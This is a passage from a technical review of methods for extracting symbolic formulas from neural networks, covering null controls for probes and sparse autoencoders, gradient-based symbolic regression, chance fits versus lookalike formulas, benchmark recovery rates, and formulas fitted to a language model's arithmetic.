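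Linear maps were more informative. On the largest model, the linear match improved during training along with the model's accuracy, and came close to perfect only at the end. An algorithm can therefore fail the test when the map is restricted. However, the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task. A linear map can also miss a variable that the network stores in a more complicated form. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, the linear match dropped sharply in the third layer, while the unrestricted match stayed nearly perfect. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be.

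Their most useful result for anyone extracting laws came from changing the held-out data. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but contained names that had also appeared in training, and the unrestricted map appeared to match even the random model. When they tested on entirely different names, the map failed on the random model but still matched the trained model perfectly.

### What methods find in untrained networks

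A *null control* runs the same method where no learned law can exist, for example on shuffled data or on an untrained network with random weights. If the method returns an equally good explanation there, its success on the trained network is weak evidence.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed an early control for probes. Suppose a probe can tell from a network's activations whether a word is a noun or a verb. The network may already encode this distinction, or the probe may have learned it during its own training. To separate these explanations, a researcher assigns every word a random part of speech and trains the same kind of probe on these labels. The network cannot have learned random labels, so any success should come from the probe. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.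 Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural-network probes with similar accuracy.

This control assumes that activations cannot help a probe predict random labels, which *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions. Activations that identify a word do help, because the probe can then look up the word's label. The paper reports a probe that scored about 94 per cent on real parts of speech and 74 per cent on random ones. Those scores would make the probe unselective, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The right control depends on which shortcut a researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests whether probes rely only on a state's position in a chain of reasoning, by shuffling the labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes did better with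 the real labels.

Similar problems affect *sparse autoencoders*, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature matches a concept people recognise. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights. A feature that looks meaningful may therefore reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the transformer learned.

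*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. Some places matched by chance because so many were tested, and a standard statistical correction removes such matches. Matches in random networks are harder to rule out, because these networks' activations do contain information about the input.

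The paper demonstrates this with BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing. The researchers then gave BERT new random weights 100 times and trained probes on each version. They calculated

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random versions that score at least as high}}{1 + \text{number of random versions}}$$

If four of the 100 random versions matched the trained one, p would be 5/101, or about 0.05. By this test, no layer of the trained BERT was significantly better than the random versions, although the later layers showed a growing advantage. The probes used only 1,000 sentences, so a larger experiment might find a difference. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better. The other layers may still contain that information, since much of it is already in the numbers that represent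 each word before the first layer. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, which doesn't establish that training put it there.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat an explanation as an estimate from limited data, as a medical researcher would treat the effect of a drug. They would first state which questions the explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure error. A question might be what the network outputs for a given input, or what it would output if someone set a certain activation to zero. The error of an explanation e is then its average error over the questions:

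$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\,\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ \text{answer to } q \text{ from } e)\big]$$

where D measures the difference between two answers. In a SymTorch search, the questions are the component's outputs on sample inputs, the allowed explanations are the formulas PySR can build, and D is the squared error.

An explanation is *identifiable* if it alone has the lowest error. If several tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them, along with the uncertainty and the results of null controls. Researchers can also ask more questions. If at least one explanation answers every question perfectly, a new question may shrink the set of perfect explanations but can't enlarge it. In the XOR example, asking what happens when P and Q are both 0 would eliminate at least one of the two explanations.

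### A transformer that does symbolic regression

Some transformers do symbolic regression themselves. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) studied one of them, NeSymReS, which takes a table of numbers and outputs a formula one symbol at a time. They looked for the attention heads and small networks that make it output a particular symbol, such as a sine. Their search tried different sets of components and replaced the activations of all the others, either with averages or with activations from altered inputs. It favoured small sets that preserved the transformer's accuracy.

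Researchers found 28 circuits for eight symbols, using several ways of replacing activations and measuring success. A circuit counted as correct if it stayed within 10 percentage points of the full model's performance, the model scored below 25 per cent without it, and it contained no unnecessary components. On 400 equations not used in the search, 13 of the 28 circuits met all three conditions.

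The circuit found for the sine depended on the version of the search, with five versions returning circuits of 52 to 69 components. The transformer always ranked the sine among its top three choices when it ran on the 52-component or the 57-component circuit alone, and never did when either circuit was disabled. The circuits cover between 40 and 78 per cent of the model, so they are not compact explanations either. They show which components matter but do not give a rule for when a sine belongs in the formula.

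Even after van Breda and Acar replaced the activations of every component they were testing, a plus sign was among the top three choices 99 per cent of the time, because plus signs are so common in the training equations. A circuit for addition could therefore pass a top-three accuracy test without contributing anything.

They also trained probes on components inside and outside the circuits. Accuracy was usually a little higher inside, but the difference was significant only for the logarithm. Probes could predict the next symbol from components that were not needed to produce it. A researcher who chose components by probe accuracy could easily fit a formula to one that has little effect on the output.

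### Are short formulas less exposed?

One reply to the critics is that short formulas are far less numerous than arbitrary maps. An alphabet of ten symbols gives about 11 million strings of up to seven symbols, while a hundred yes-or-no answers can form about 10³⁰ patterns. A formula that short is therefore very unlikely to match a hundred unrelated answers by chance, whereas a lookup table can match any pattern. Adjustable constants and long searches make chance fits more likely, but a search for short formulas can still fail. In the 2020 particle experiments, for example, the search recovered no force law from the standard networks, even though those networks predicted the motion well.

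This reply works only if the researcher fixes the variables before looking for the formula. Any relation y = f(x), however complicated, becomes y = 2z if the researcher defines z as f(x)/2. The formula is short because z contains all the complexity. A researcher who trains a flexible network to turn activations into variables, and then finds a simple law between those variables, faces the same problem as Sutter and colleagues.

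Choosing the shortest explanation also does not guarantee a single answer. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring sparser circuits still left more than one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account. But much of the ambiguity they found concerns the steps of a calculation, and many laws make no claim about those. The formulas x(y + 2) and xy + 2x describe different steps, since one adds before multiplying and the other multiplies first, but they are the same law because they give the same result for every x and y. A law that relates only a component's inputs and outputs is therefore easier to establish than an algorithm for what happens inside it.

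### Do several explanations matter?

Another reply is that several explanations can all be useful. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities but make the same predictions. MIPS depends on a network having many equivalent versions, because it picks the most readable one before extracting a program.

The reply holds as long as the explanations agree on everything the researcher wants to predict. The Discrete Transformer's two equivalent formulas for a spring, yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ and yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁, predict the spring equally well. But if a researcher adds 1 to the latest output, yₜ₋₁, before feeding it back into the model, the next output should rise by 1 under the first formula and stay the same under the second. Anyone who wants to correct or control the model has to know which formula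 it follows.

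## Can the right variables be found automatically?

A formula can be short only if its variables suit it. Suppose that y is the product of two quantities, y = ab, which has complexity 3. Now suppose a network stores a and b as two activations, u and v, that are rotated by 30 degrees, so that a = 0.87u − 0.5v and b = 0.5u + 0.87v. In terms of the activations, the same law is

$$y = 0.43u^2 + 0.5uv - 0.43v^2$$

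which has complexity 17. If the network spreads a and b over 100 activations, each of them becomes a weighted sum of 100 terms, and their product has complexity 799. No current search is likely to find a formula of that size.

Training does little to make a network store a and b separately, because the next layer's weights can undo a rotation that mixes them. MIPS uses this freedom to simplify a network before interpreting it. The same freedom explains why the messages in graph networks match weighted sums of the force components rather than the individual components. There is less freedom where a network applies a fixed nonlinear function to each activation separately, because later weights usually can't undo a rotation that comes before the function.

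Much of the disagreement among the three views is about this question. Those who expect to find laws can blame a failed search on the choice of variables. Those who think networks hold many local rules reply that no choice of variables would have helped. Critics add that a flexible enough choice can make almost any relation look compact. A convincing method must therefore be constrained so that it can't build the law into the variables it finds.

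### Formulas for neurons as they are

The simplest approach is to use the network's neurons as the variables, without searching for better ones. Luo, Lu and colleagues (2022) introduced SRNet in *Exploring Hidden Semantics in Neural Networks with Symbolic Regression*. SRNet searches for a formula for each layer in terms of the neurons in the previous layer. It assumes that all the neurons in a layer compute the same function, each with its own scale and offset. Substituting each layer's formula into the next gives a formula for the whole network.

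One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned the electric force between two charges, q₁q₂/(4πεr²), where ε is a property of the material around them. SRNet's formula for the network was

$$0.022L^4 + 3.22\sin(0.0068L^4 - 0.0007) + 0.006, \qquad L = 1 + 0.46\log\frac{q_1q_2}{\varepsilon\, r^{1.5}}$$

SRNet's combined formula groups the charges and ε correctly, but the power of r is 1.5 instead of 2, and few people would recognise the rest. For another network of similar size, the combined formula was too long for the paper's table. SRNet did well on four of five classification tasks. On the fifth, which used mushroom data, its test accuracy was 76 per cent, while two methods that fit many local models reached 94 and 98 per cent.

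The logarithm, the fourth power and the sine in the electric-force formula all act on one quantity and mostly just stretch or squeeze it, so a search that could ignore these distortions would have much less to find.

### Matching the direction of a gradient

Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, proposed a search that does this. He assumes that a neuron computes f(x) = φ(g(x)), where g is a short formula and φ is an unknown function that always rises or always falls. The gradient of f, written ∇f, lists how fast f changes as each input changes. By the chain rule,

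$$\nabla f = \varphi'(g)\,\nabla g$$

At any given point, φ′(g) is a single number, so it changes the gradient's length but not the line it lies along. Dividing each gradient by its length removes the effect of φ, except that the gradient points the opposite way where φ is decreasing.

For example, suppose a neuron computes tanh(x² + y²), where tanh is an S-shaped curve. Its gradient is

$$\nabla \tanh(x^2 + y^2) = \left(1 - \tanh^2(x^2 + y^2)\right)(2x,\, 2y)$$

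and dividing by the length leaves (x, y)/√(x² + y²), exactly as for x² + y². At the point (0.6, 0.8), the gradient of x² + y² is (1.2, 1.6) and that of the neuron is about (0.50, 0.67). After division, both are (0.6, 0.8).

Wetzel adapted PySR's search engine to compare gradients instead of values. For each candidate formula, it computes the normalised gradient at every data point and measures its squared distance from the neuron's normalised gradient. The squared distance is 0 when the two gradients point the same way, 2 when they are at right angles and 4 when they are opposite.

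He tested the method on networks trained to sort points into two classes, for instance by whether x₁² + 2x₂² exceeds 1. On six such problems, the search recovered the right form in four, and symbolic regression applied directly to the class labels did so in three. One of the search's four correct forms lay on a flat part of the Pareto front, where a selection score would probably have missed it.

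In one of the two misses, the rule was x₁x₂/D > 1, where D is a sum of two squares, and the search returned x₁x₂ − D. Because D is positive, x₁x₂/D is greater than 1 exactly when x₁x₂ − D is greater than 0, so the two formulas put every point in the same class. Wetzel attributes the mismatch to an approximation, but the network may have learned x₁x₂ − D, in which case the search recovered it correctly. In the other miss, the rule used x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + 2x₂², and the search returned a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂, whose square is close to the right formula but cannot equal it. Here too, the labels fix only the boundary between the classes, and the network can compute something else away from it.

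In a seventh problem, x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ were both above 1 in one class and both below 1 in the other, so either product was enough to classify every point. A direct search on the labels found x₁x₂. The gradient search on the network found x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and the network's output followed that sum closely but did not closely follow either product alone. The formula that best explains the data can therefore be the wrong formula for describing the network.

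### Invariants and conserved quantities

Patel and Wetzel (2025), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, applied the method to networks trained without specifying which quantity they should compute. They used *Siamese networks*, which run the same network on several inputs and compare the outputs. They trained each one on triplets to give similar values to the first two inputs and a different value to the third. In some experiments, the first two inputs were measurements of one moving particle at different times, and the third came from another path. The easiest way to meet the training goal is to compute a quantity that stays constant along a path, such as energy.

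In other experiments, the first two inputs were the same matrix written in two sets of coordinates. Its entries change with the coordinates, but its trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) and its determinant do not. The networks tended to learn the trace. To get them to learn the determinant, Patel and Wetzel had to train them on matrices that all had the same trace.

| Data | Quantity that stays constant | Formula found |
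|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 matrices | A₁₁ + A₂₂ + A₃₃ + A₄₄ | A₁₁ + A₂₂ + A₃₃ + A₄₄ |
| 2 × 2 matrices with equal trace | A₁₁A₂₂ − A₁₂A₂₁ | A₁₂A₂₁ − A₁₁A₂₂ |
| Particle on a spring | ½v² + ½x² | v² + x² |
| Particle in a steeper potential | ½v² + ½x² + exp(x + 1) | v² + x² + exp(x + 1.684) |
| Particle orbiting a centre | x₁v₂ − x₂v₁ | x₂v₁ − x₁v₂ |
| Events in spacetime | t² − x₁² − x₂² − x₃² | x₁² + x₂² + x₃² − t² |

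All 12 experiments gave the right quantity, up to a factor or a change of sign. Even the odd-looking 1.684 is nearly right, because doubling exp(x + 1) gives exp(x + 1.693).

These results were not fully automatic, because they relied partly on known answers. Patel and Wetzel reported the formula on each Pareto front that was closest to the known answer, although they say it was often at the steepest drop in error, where a selection score would also have found it. In some cases the network had learned a polynomial that merely resembled the right formula. They fixed this by sampling a wider range of inputs, but someone looking for an unknown law would not have known that anything needed fixing.

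The method also removes only the ambiguity in how a variable is stretched. Wetzel says it cannot capture information spread over several neurons, and Patel and Wetzel avoided this problem by passing everything through a single neuron. The method needs inputs that vary smoothly and mean something to a reader, such as positions and speeds, but the words that go into a language model do not vary smoothly.

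### Learning coordinates and dynamics together

When several quantities are mixed, a network can learn to separate them. Tan and colleagues tried this on the Lorenz system. They simulated one long path and turned its three variables into ten measurements, each a random weighted sum of the three. They trained a three-part model to predict how fast the measurements change. A linear encoder reduces the ten measurements to three activations, a small network computes how fast those activations change, and a decoder reverses the encoder. Because the encoder and decoder can only form weighted sums, the small network has to learn the dynamics.

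PySR then found three equations for the small network. Lorenz's first equation is 10(y − x). The first one from the search, where h₀, h₁ and h₂ are the activations, was

$$\dot h_0 = (11.59 - 0.14h_2)(h_2 - h_0) + (0.82h_1 + 4.16)(0.50h_2 + 0.61h_0 + h_1 + 7.09) - 34.48$$

which has complexity 29 instead of 5. Even so, when Tan and colleagues ran the equations forward and converted the result to the original variables, it traced the two-lobed shape for which the Lorenz system is known.

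They attribute the different equations to the arbitrary coordinates and to the network's errors. The errors must play some part, because another of the equations contains the term 0.01h₁h₂². Lorenz's equations multiply at most two variables together, and replacing the variables with weighted sums cannot produce a product of three.

On a later stretch of the path used in training, the network had the lowest squared error, 8.2. Replacing the network with the formulas raised the error to 15.7, and retraining the encoder around them lowered it to 12.7. But over 200 new paths from random starting points, both versions with formulas did much better than the network. Tan and colleagues suspect that the network had learned piecewise rules that suited only the one path. As with the dark-matter formula, the equations seem to be a better description of the world than of the network.

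The experiment shows that a network can undo a mixture under favorable conditions. The model had the right number of activations in the middle, three, and a linear encoder was enough because the mixture was linear. Tan and colleagues also needed the original mixture to convert the path back. Without it, a researcher could look for the weighted sums of h₀, h₁ and h₂ that make the equations shortest.

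Other methods search for short equations as part of training. The SINDy autoencoder, which Tan and colleagues used as their model for the Lorenz test, allows a more flexible encoder but keeps SINDy's fixed library of terms. *Explainable AI* (2026), a review, describes a technique called disentangled sparsity, which writes each learned coordinate as a formula in only a few of the original measurements. A reader could then see what the coordinates mean as well as how they change.

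### Principal components in a language model

A language model has many activations, and nobody knows how many quantities they carry. Tan and colleagues tested SymTorch on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba, mainly to see if formulas could make it faster. Each of its 28 layers contains a small network that takes in 1,536 activations and outputs 1,536. That is too many variables for PySR, so they first reduced the number with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the weighted sum of activations that varies most over a sample of text, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. They kept 32 components of the input and 8 of the output and searched for 8 formulas per layer.

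They measured the damage by *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. The original model's perplexity was about 10.8. They compared the formulas with two controls. One skipped the small networks entirely, and the other kept them but reduced their inputs and outputs to the same 32 and 8 components. The table gives the increase in perplexity, starting with the layers where replacement did the least harm.

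| Layers changed | Formulas | PCA only | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 |
| 4 | 2.547 | 2.955 | 3.815 |
| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 |
| 10 | 19.723 | 58.727 | 40.816 |

With four layers replaced, the model ran 9.8 per cent faster and used 10.7 per cent less memory. For the first few layers, the formulas degraded the model about as much as PCA alone did, so Tan and colleagues conclude that the reduction to a few components, not the formulas, limits the method.

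That is probably right about the damage, but it shows little about how well formulas can describe a layer. With one layer changed, PCA alone undid only about a fifth of the harm of skipping the layer, so the formulas had very little left to reproduce. Some of that fifth may come from restoring the layer's average output, which PCA does automatically. Tan and colleagues did not compare the formulas with constants or plain weighted sums of the same 32 components, so we can't tell whether the search found anything more interesting. In the second layer, however, the formulas were clearly the problem, since PCA alone raised perplexity by 4.8 and the formulas raised it by 1,982.

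A person could not usefully check these formulas, none of which the paper prints. Each variable is a weighted sum of 1,536 activations, so writing out the components for one layer takes about 61,000 numbers. That is far fewer than the roughly 41 million weights they replace, and a computer could check the arithmetic. But a reader who doesn't know what a component stands for cannot tell whether a formula containing it is reasonable, or when it should fail.

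PCA is also a poor way to find the variables of a law, because it picks the directions that vary most, not the ones that make the law simple. In the example of y = ab, if a and b vary independently and by the same amount, every direction in their plane has the same variance, so PCA cannot single out a and b. It can also discard a quantity that varies little but matters a lot. Tan and colleagues suggest choosing the components and the formulas together, which might help with both problems. But it would also give the search more freedom to produce a short law that the network does not implement.

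### More quantities than activations

In many networks, no rotation would be enough. *Superposition* is the storage of more quantities than there are activations, so that each activation carries several at once. Suppose a network stores three quantities, p, q and r, in two activations:

$$a_1 = p - 0.5q - 0.5r, \qquad a_2 = 0.87q - 0.87r$$

If p, q and r are never negative and only one of them is above zero at a time, later layers can recover which one it is and its size. If all three equal 1, both activations are 0 and their values can't be recovered. This loss matters little if the quantities rarely occur together. But a formula for a₁ mixes three unrelated quantities, and rotating two activations can only give two variables.

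Sparse autoencoders are the usual tool for undoing superposition, and they can produce more features than there are activations. Running PySR on those features instead of the raw activations is an obvious idea, but no example appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. *PhysSAE* (2026), which trains sparse autoencoders on physics-informed networks, mentions this as a way to automate a step that still depends on handwritten lists of concepts.

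The results in *PhysSAE* are mixed. On one equation for fluid flow, the best-matching features had an average correlation of 0.96 with known physical quantities. However, about 149 features were active at once, which is a lot of variables for a short formula. The features also changed when the autoencoder was retrained, with an average cosine similarity between runs of about 0.35, where 1 would mean pointing in the same direction. Two researchers could therefore write the same network's law in different variables.

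Features may also be the wrong kind of variable. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept, but a law such as y = ab needs amounts. *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (2026), which uses features to adjust a fluid simulation network, makes a similar point about physics, where features have to follow continuous change. According to *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, no single feature can capture a whole curved structure, though a group of them can. If a model stores numbers along a curve, a search might therefore find several features that each cover part of the curve, instead of the one number the law depends on. Claflin's *Feature Integration Spaces* also reports that sparse autoencoders consistently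 leave some features that respond to unrelated concepts.

Known symmetries could narrow the choice of variables. *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability* finds that, for autoencoders trained on synthetic images, a single matrix can describe how the activations change when an image is rotated. Sparse autoencoders that take this into account produced more useful features than ordinary ones. The matrix is a compact law about activations that holds without an interpretation of each one, but someone has to know which symmetry to look for.

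### What would settle the question

A good test would use networks whose laws are known but whose variables are hidden. One team could train an ordinary network, without separate parts, on a task that follows a known law. They would check that the network has learned the law and that the law is short when written in some set of variables, then rotate the activations at random. A second team, given only the network and its inputs, would have to work out how many variables there are, find them, and commit to one formula before seeing the answer. None of the experiments above meets all these conditions, since Patel and Wetzel used the known answers to pick formulas and Tan and colleagues set the number of variables in the Lorenz model.

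The second team should also repeat the search on copies of the network trained from different random starts. Each search should find the same law, though its variables may be stretched or mixed in ways that a fixed rule can undo. As a null control, the team should run the same procedure on untrained networks, where it should find no law as short and accurate.

If a method passed this test and then found short, stable laws in the layers of a model like Qwen, that would be strong evidence that compact laws are common and that earlier searches used the wrong variables. If it kept finding the planted laws but found no compact laws in ordinary language models, the case for many local rules would be much stronger, because a poor choice of variables would be a less plausible explanation for the failure.

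## Can a search tell the right formula from a lookalike?

A search can have the right variables and still return the wrong formula. It may return a *chance fit*, which matches the data by luck because the search tried so many formulas that one was likely to match. Or it may return a *lookalike*, which stays close to the true formula over the range of the data but differs from it elsewhere. More data from the same range will expose a chance fit but not a lookalike.

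### Chance fits

Suppose a researcher runs a search on 20 data points that are pure noise. A single unrelated formula, scaled and shifted to fit as well as possible, has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching an R² of 0.75. If the search tries a million such formulas, the best of them will probably reach about 0.75 and look like a discovery. With 1,000 data points, the best of a million would reach only about 0.02.

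This is only a rough estimate, because it assumes that the formulas are independent. In a real search, many candidates are nearly the same, such as x² and x² + 0.1x, so a million of them offer fewer chances of a lucky match. But tuning the constants inside each formula adds chances, and real searches try far more than a million formulas. In SymTorch's *LLM Learned Operations*, a notebook of worked examples, PySR evaluates about 2.4 million formulas a second. Tan and colleagues report that similar searches took 5 to 15 minutes, which at that rate is roughly a billion formulas. With 50 data points, the best of a billion independent formulas would explain a little over half the variation in pure noise.

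A chance fit usually changes when the sample changes, as the five unrelated gravity formulas from the orbit transformer did.

### Lookalikes

The parabola that could be mistaken for a cosine in a Kolmogorov-Arnold network is a lookalike. So is x − x³/6, which stays within 0.009 of sin x between −1 and 1 but is off by 1.64 at x = 3. If a researcher's measurements are accurate only to 0.01, a million more data points between −1 and 1 would barely help tell x − x³/6 from sin x.

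*ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of x² and x² + log x. At x = 100, the logarithm adds only 4.6 to 10,000, so one per cent noise hides it. At x = 0.1, x² is 0.01 and the logarithm is −2.3, so the difference is obvious. The paper also fits a polynomial to the first 35 minutes of a cooling object's temperature. The polynomial fits that period well but predicts that the object will later become colder than the room.

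A search can also return a lookalike because it lacks an operation that the right formula needs. SymTorch's default operations are addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sines and exponentials. If a component computes a logarithm, a search with these settings is likely to return a formula that only resembles one.

One of the force laws that Tan and colleagues count as recovered may be a lookalike. For charged particles, the search found a message proportional to

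$$\frac{q_1 q_2\,\Delta x}{r^2\,(r + 0.036)}$$

plus small constants, where the true law has r³ in the denominator. At a distance of 1, the extra 0.036 weakens the force by 3.5 per cent, which is easy to overlook. At a distance of 0.1, it weakens the force by 27 per cent. The network may really have learned a force that is too weak at short range, or the search may have added the constant to fit a few unusual points. Running the message function on many pairs of very close particles would show which.

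Lookalikes are a bigger danger than chance fits when the data come from a network. Most networks give the same output for the same input, and a researcher can run them on as many inputs as she likes, so she can rule out a chance fit by testing the formula on a million fresh inputs. That test will not expose a lookalike if the fresh inputs come from the same range as the old ones.

A network is also only an approximation of whatever law it has learned. If a network trained on sin x between −1 and 1 is off by 0.01, x − x³/6 may describe it as well as sin x does. These errors are the same on every run, so averaging repeated runs cannot remove them. Testing the network at x = 3 may not help either, because it will probably follow neither formula that far outside its training range. The most useful extra inputs are ones that the network handles well but that the fitting data missed.

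In *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression*, Morales and Sheppard (2025) use the fact that a trained network gives an output for any input values. They vary one input at a time while holding the others at random values, then repeat this with the others held at different values. Suppose the network has learned 5 log x₁ (sin(x₂²) + 1) − 4. For any fixed x₂, the output should have the form a log x₁ + b, with constants that can depend on x₂. A lookalike has to fit all of these curves with a single form, which is harder than fitting one curve. In their tests, the method consistently found the correct form of the equation, while the methods they compared it with often did not.

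### How often searches recover the right formula

Researchers measure recovery by generating data from a known formula and checking whether the search returns it. The standard benchmark, SRBench, came out in 2021. *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025) notes that it contains 130 problems with a known formula and 122 without, so researchers can measure only accuracy on nearly half of the problems.

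Its successor also concentrates on accuracy. Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), in *Call for Action*, ran 25 methods 30 times on each of 24 datasets and compared their R² on a held-out quarter of the data. No method was best on every dataset. Some datasets are tiny. The one with Kepler's planetary data has six rows, so the held-out quarter is one or two planets, which many false formulas could predict.

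Kahlmeyer and colleagues argue that accuracy within the range of the training data is a misleading measure of whether a search has found the right formula. Their benchmark scores methods on recovering the formula itself, and keeps the test formulas secret so that nobody can tune a program to them and language models are unlikely to have seen them. They add that every known method recovers fewer formulas as the formulas get longer.

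The table shows how steep this decline can be. It gives the percentage of runs that recovered each formula, from *Improving Monte Carlo Tree Search for Symbolic Regression* (2025). DSR uses a neural network to propose formulas, NGGP combines such a network with genetic search, and the last column gives results for the paper's own method.

| Formula | PySR | DSR | NGGP | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
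| x³ + x² + x | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| x⁴ + x³ + x² + x | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| x⁵ + x⁴ + x³ + x² + x | 70 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| x⁶ + x⁵ + x⁴ + x³ + x² + x | 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| log(x + 1) + log(x² + 1) | 35 | 35 | 96 | 100 |

At least one method almost always found each of the five formulas, so the data were enough to identify them, and PySR's failures come from its search. In the standard version of this test, the polynomials have 20 data points between −1 and 1, where shorter formulas can fit very closely, and PySR may have settled on those. Because SymTorch relies on PySR, a failed search on a network component is weak evidence that the component has no short law.

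Recovery rates also depend on what counts as recovery. Martinek (2025), in *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking*, tested SymbolicRegression.jl, the engine inside PySR, on a set of physics formulas. An earlier team had reported that the engine recovered 26.7 per cent of them. Martinek's version of the benchmark accepts a list of equivalent forms for each formula and stops the search when the program finds one. With these changes, the rate rose to 44.7 per cent. Another program, TiSR, reached 69.4 per cent.

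Other papers may use "recovery" to mean predictive accuracy. *AutoSINDy* (2026) counts an equation as recovered if its R² is above 0.99 on a path the search did not use. The paper therefore adds a stricter measure, the number of correct terms divided by the total number of correct, missing and extra terms. An equation with four of the five true terms and three extra ones scores 4/(4 + 1 + 3) = 0.5, although it might predict the path almost perfectly.

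A method can recover the most formulas without being the most accurate. *MOSAIC-SR* (2026) reports the highest recovery rate on every dataset tested, but only a top-two place for accuracy. Language models that propose equations may also have memorized the answers, so LLM-SRBench (Shojaee et al., 2025) rewrites familiar laws in unfamiliar forms and adds new ones. The best system at the time recovered 31.5 per cent of the equations.

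All these figures may be too optimistic for networks. In a recovery test, the data come from a short formula in the variables given to the search. A network component may have no such formula, but the search will still return a Pareto front.

### Description length and the limit set by noise

The selection score doesn't depend on the number of data points. Halving the error with two extra symbols gets the same score whether there are ten points or ten thousand, although with ten points the improvement could easily be luck.

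*Description length* corrects this by treating the choice of a formula as a problem of compression. The best formula is the one that allows someone to write down both the formula and the data in the fewest bits. For n data points and a formula with k fitted constants, the total is roughly

$$\text{bits for the symbols} + \frac{k}{2}\log_2 n + \frac{n}{2}\log_2(\text{mean squared error})$$

plus a quantity that is the same for every formula. If there are eight possible symbols, each one costs 3 bits. Halving the squared error saves n/2 bits. With ten data points that is 5 bits, which does not pay for two extra symbols, while with 1,000 points it is 500 bits.

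Bayesian scoring leads to nearly the same rule. It gives each formula a starting probability before using the data, usually higher for short or familiar formulas, and multiplies this by the probability of the data if the formula is true. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum like the one above. The Bayesian machine scientist, a 2020 program by Guimerà and colleagues, bases its starting probabilities on formulas from Wikipedia. A researcher can use the final probabilities to report several plausible formulas instead of one.

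In *Fundamental Limits to Learning Closed-Form Mathematical Models from Data* (2023), Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues show that researchers can identify the true formula from the data only if the noise is below a transition point, whatever method they use.

Description length roughly explains why. Suppose a law takes 20 more bits to write down than "the answer is always the average". With 20 data points, the law saves more than those 20 bits in describing the data only if the noise variance is less than a third of the variance the law explains. With 100 points, the noise variance can be about three times the variance the law explains. The real limit is stricter, because the law also has to beat shorter formulas that are partly right.

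For a network, the difficulty is almost the opposite, because a researcher can make the sample size n as large as she likes. With enough samples, describing even a tiny repeatable deviation saves enough bits to justify a longer formula. This would happen, for example, if a component repeatably differed from sin x by 0.01. She therefore has to decide beforehand how large a deviation matters.

### Formulas for a language model's arithmetic

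Besides the multiplication formula described earlier, Tan and colleagues extracted three others from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, for adding numbers, converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and counting the ones in a string of bits. They report that the correct formula was on the Pareto front for every task except counting, but that PySR selected longer formulas with reciprocals and sines. They conclude that Llama gets most answers right and makes some systematic errors.

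The extra terms may instead memorise a few wrong answers. The paper's appendix gives the prompts and the number of search iterations (5,000), but not the number of problems or any score on problems left out of the search. SymTorch's notebook uses 50 random pairs of numbers below 1,000 for addition and multiplication, and it scores every formula on those same pairs. It runs only 1,000 iterations but prints the same addition and multiplication formulas as the paper, so the paper probably used these 50 pairs too.

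The table gives part of the notebook's Pareto front for addition, where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers.

| Formula | Complexity | Mean squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ + x₁ | 3 | 8,858 | 1.42 |
| x₀ + x₁ + 1/(x₀ − 69.006) | 8 | 5,540 | 0.36 |
| x₀ + x₁(0.98 + 1/(x₀ − 70.19)) | 10 | 1,634 | 0.61 |
| The selected formula | 22 | 1,009 | 0.11 |
| The longest formula | 30 | 705 | 0.01 |

The plain sum has by far the highest score. Tan and colleagues write that they chose formulas by score, but the selections in the notebook follow PySR's default rule, which discards formulas above an error cutoff before comparing scores. Here the cutoff is 1,057, which excluded the correct formula.

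The formula of complexity 8 shows how the longer ones work. Its term 1/(x₀ − 69.006) is close to zero for almost every whole number but about −160 at x₀ = 69, so it corrects the answer to a problem that starts with 69 and barely changes the others. Another formula in the notebook subtracts 598 at x₀ = 69 and reduces the total squared error by 360,072, almost exactly 600². Llama's answer to one problem was therefore probably 600 too low. That answer accounts for 81 per cent of the squared error of the plain sum.

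The notebook also contains the results of two searches on these 50 addition problems. They selected different formulas, one containing the sine of x₀ and the other the sine of x₁, and neither is a believable description of how Llama adds. For 70 + 500, one formula predicts that Llama will answer about 447 and the other about −2,460.

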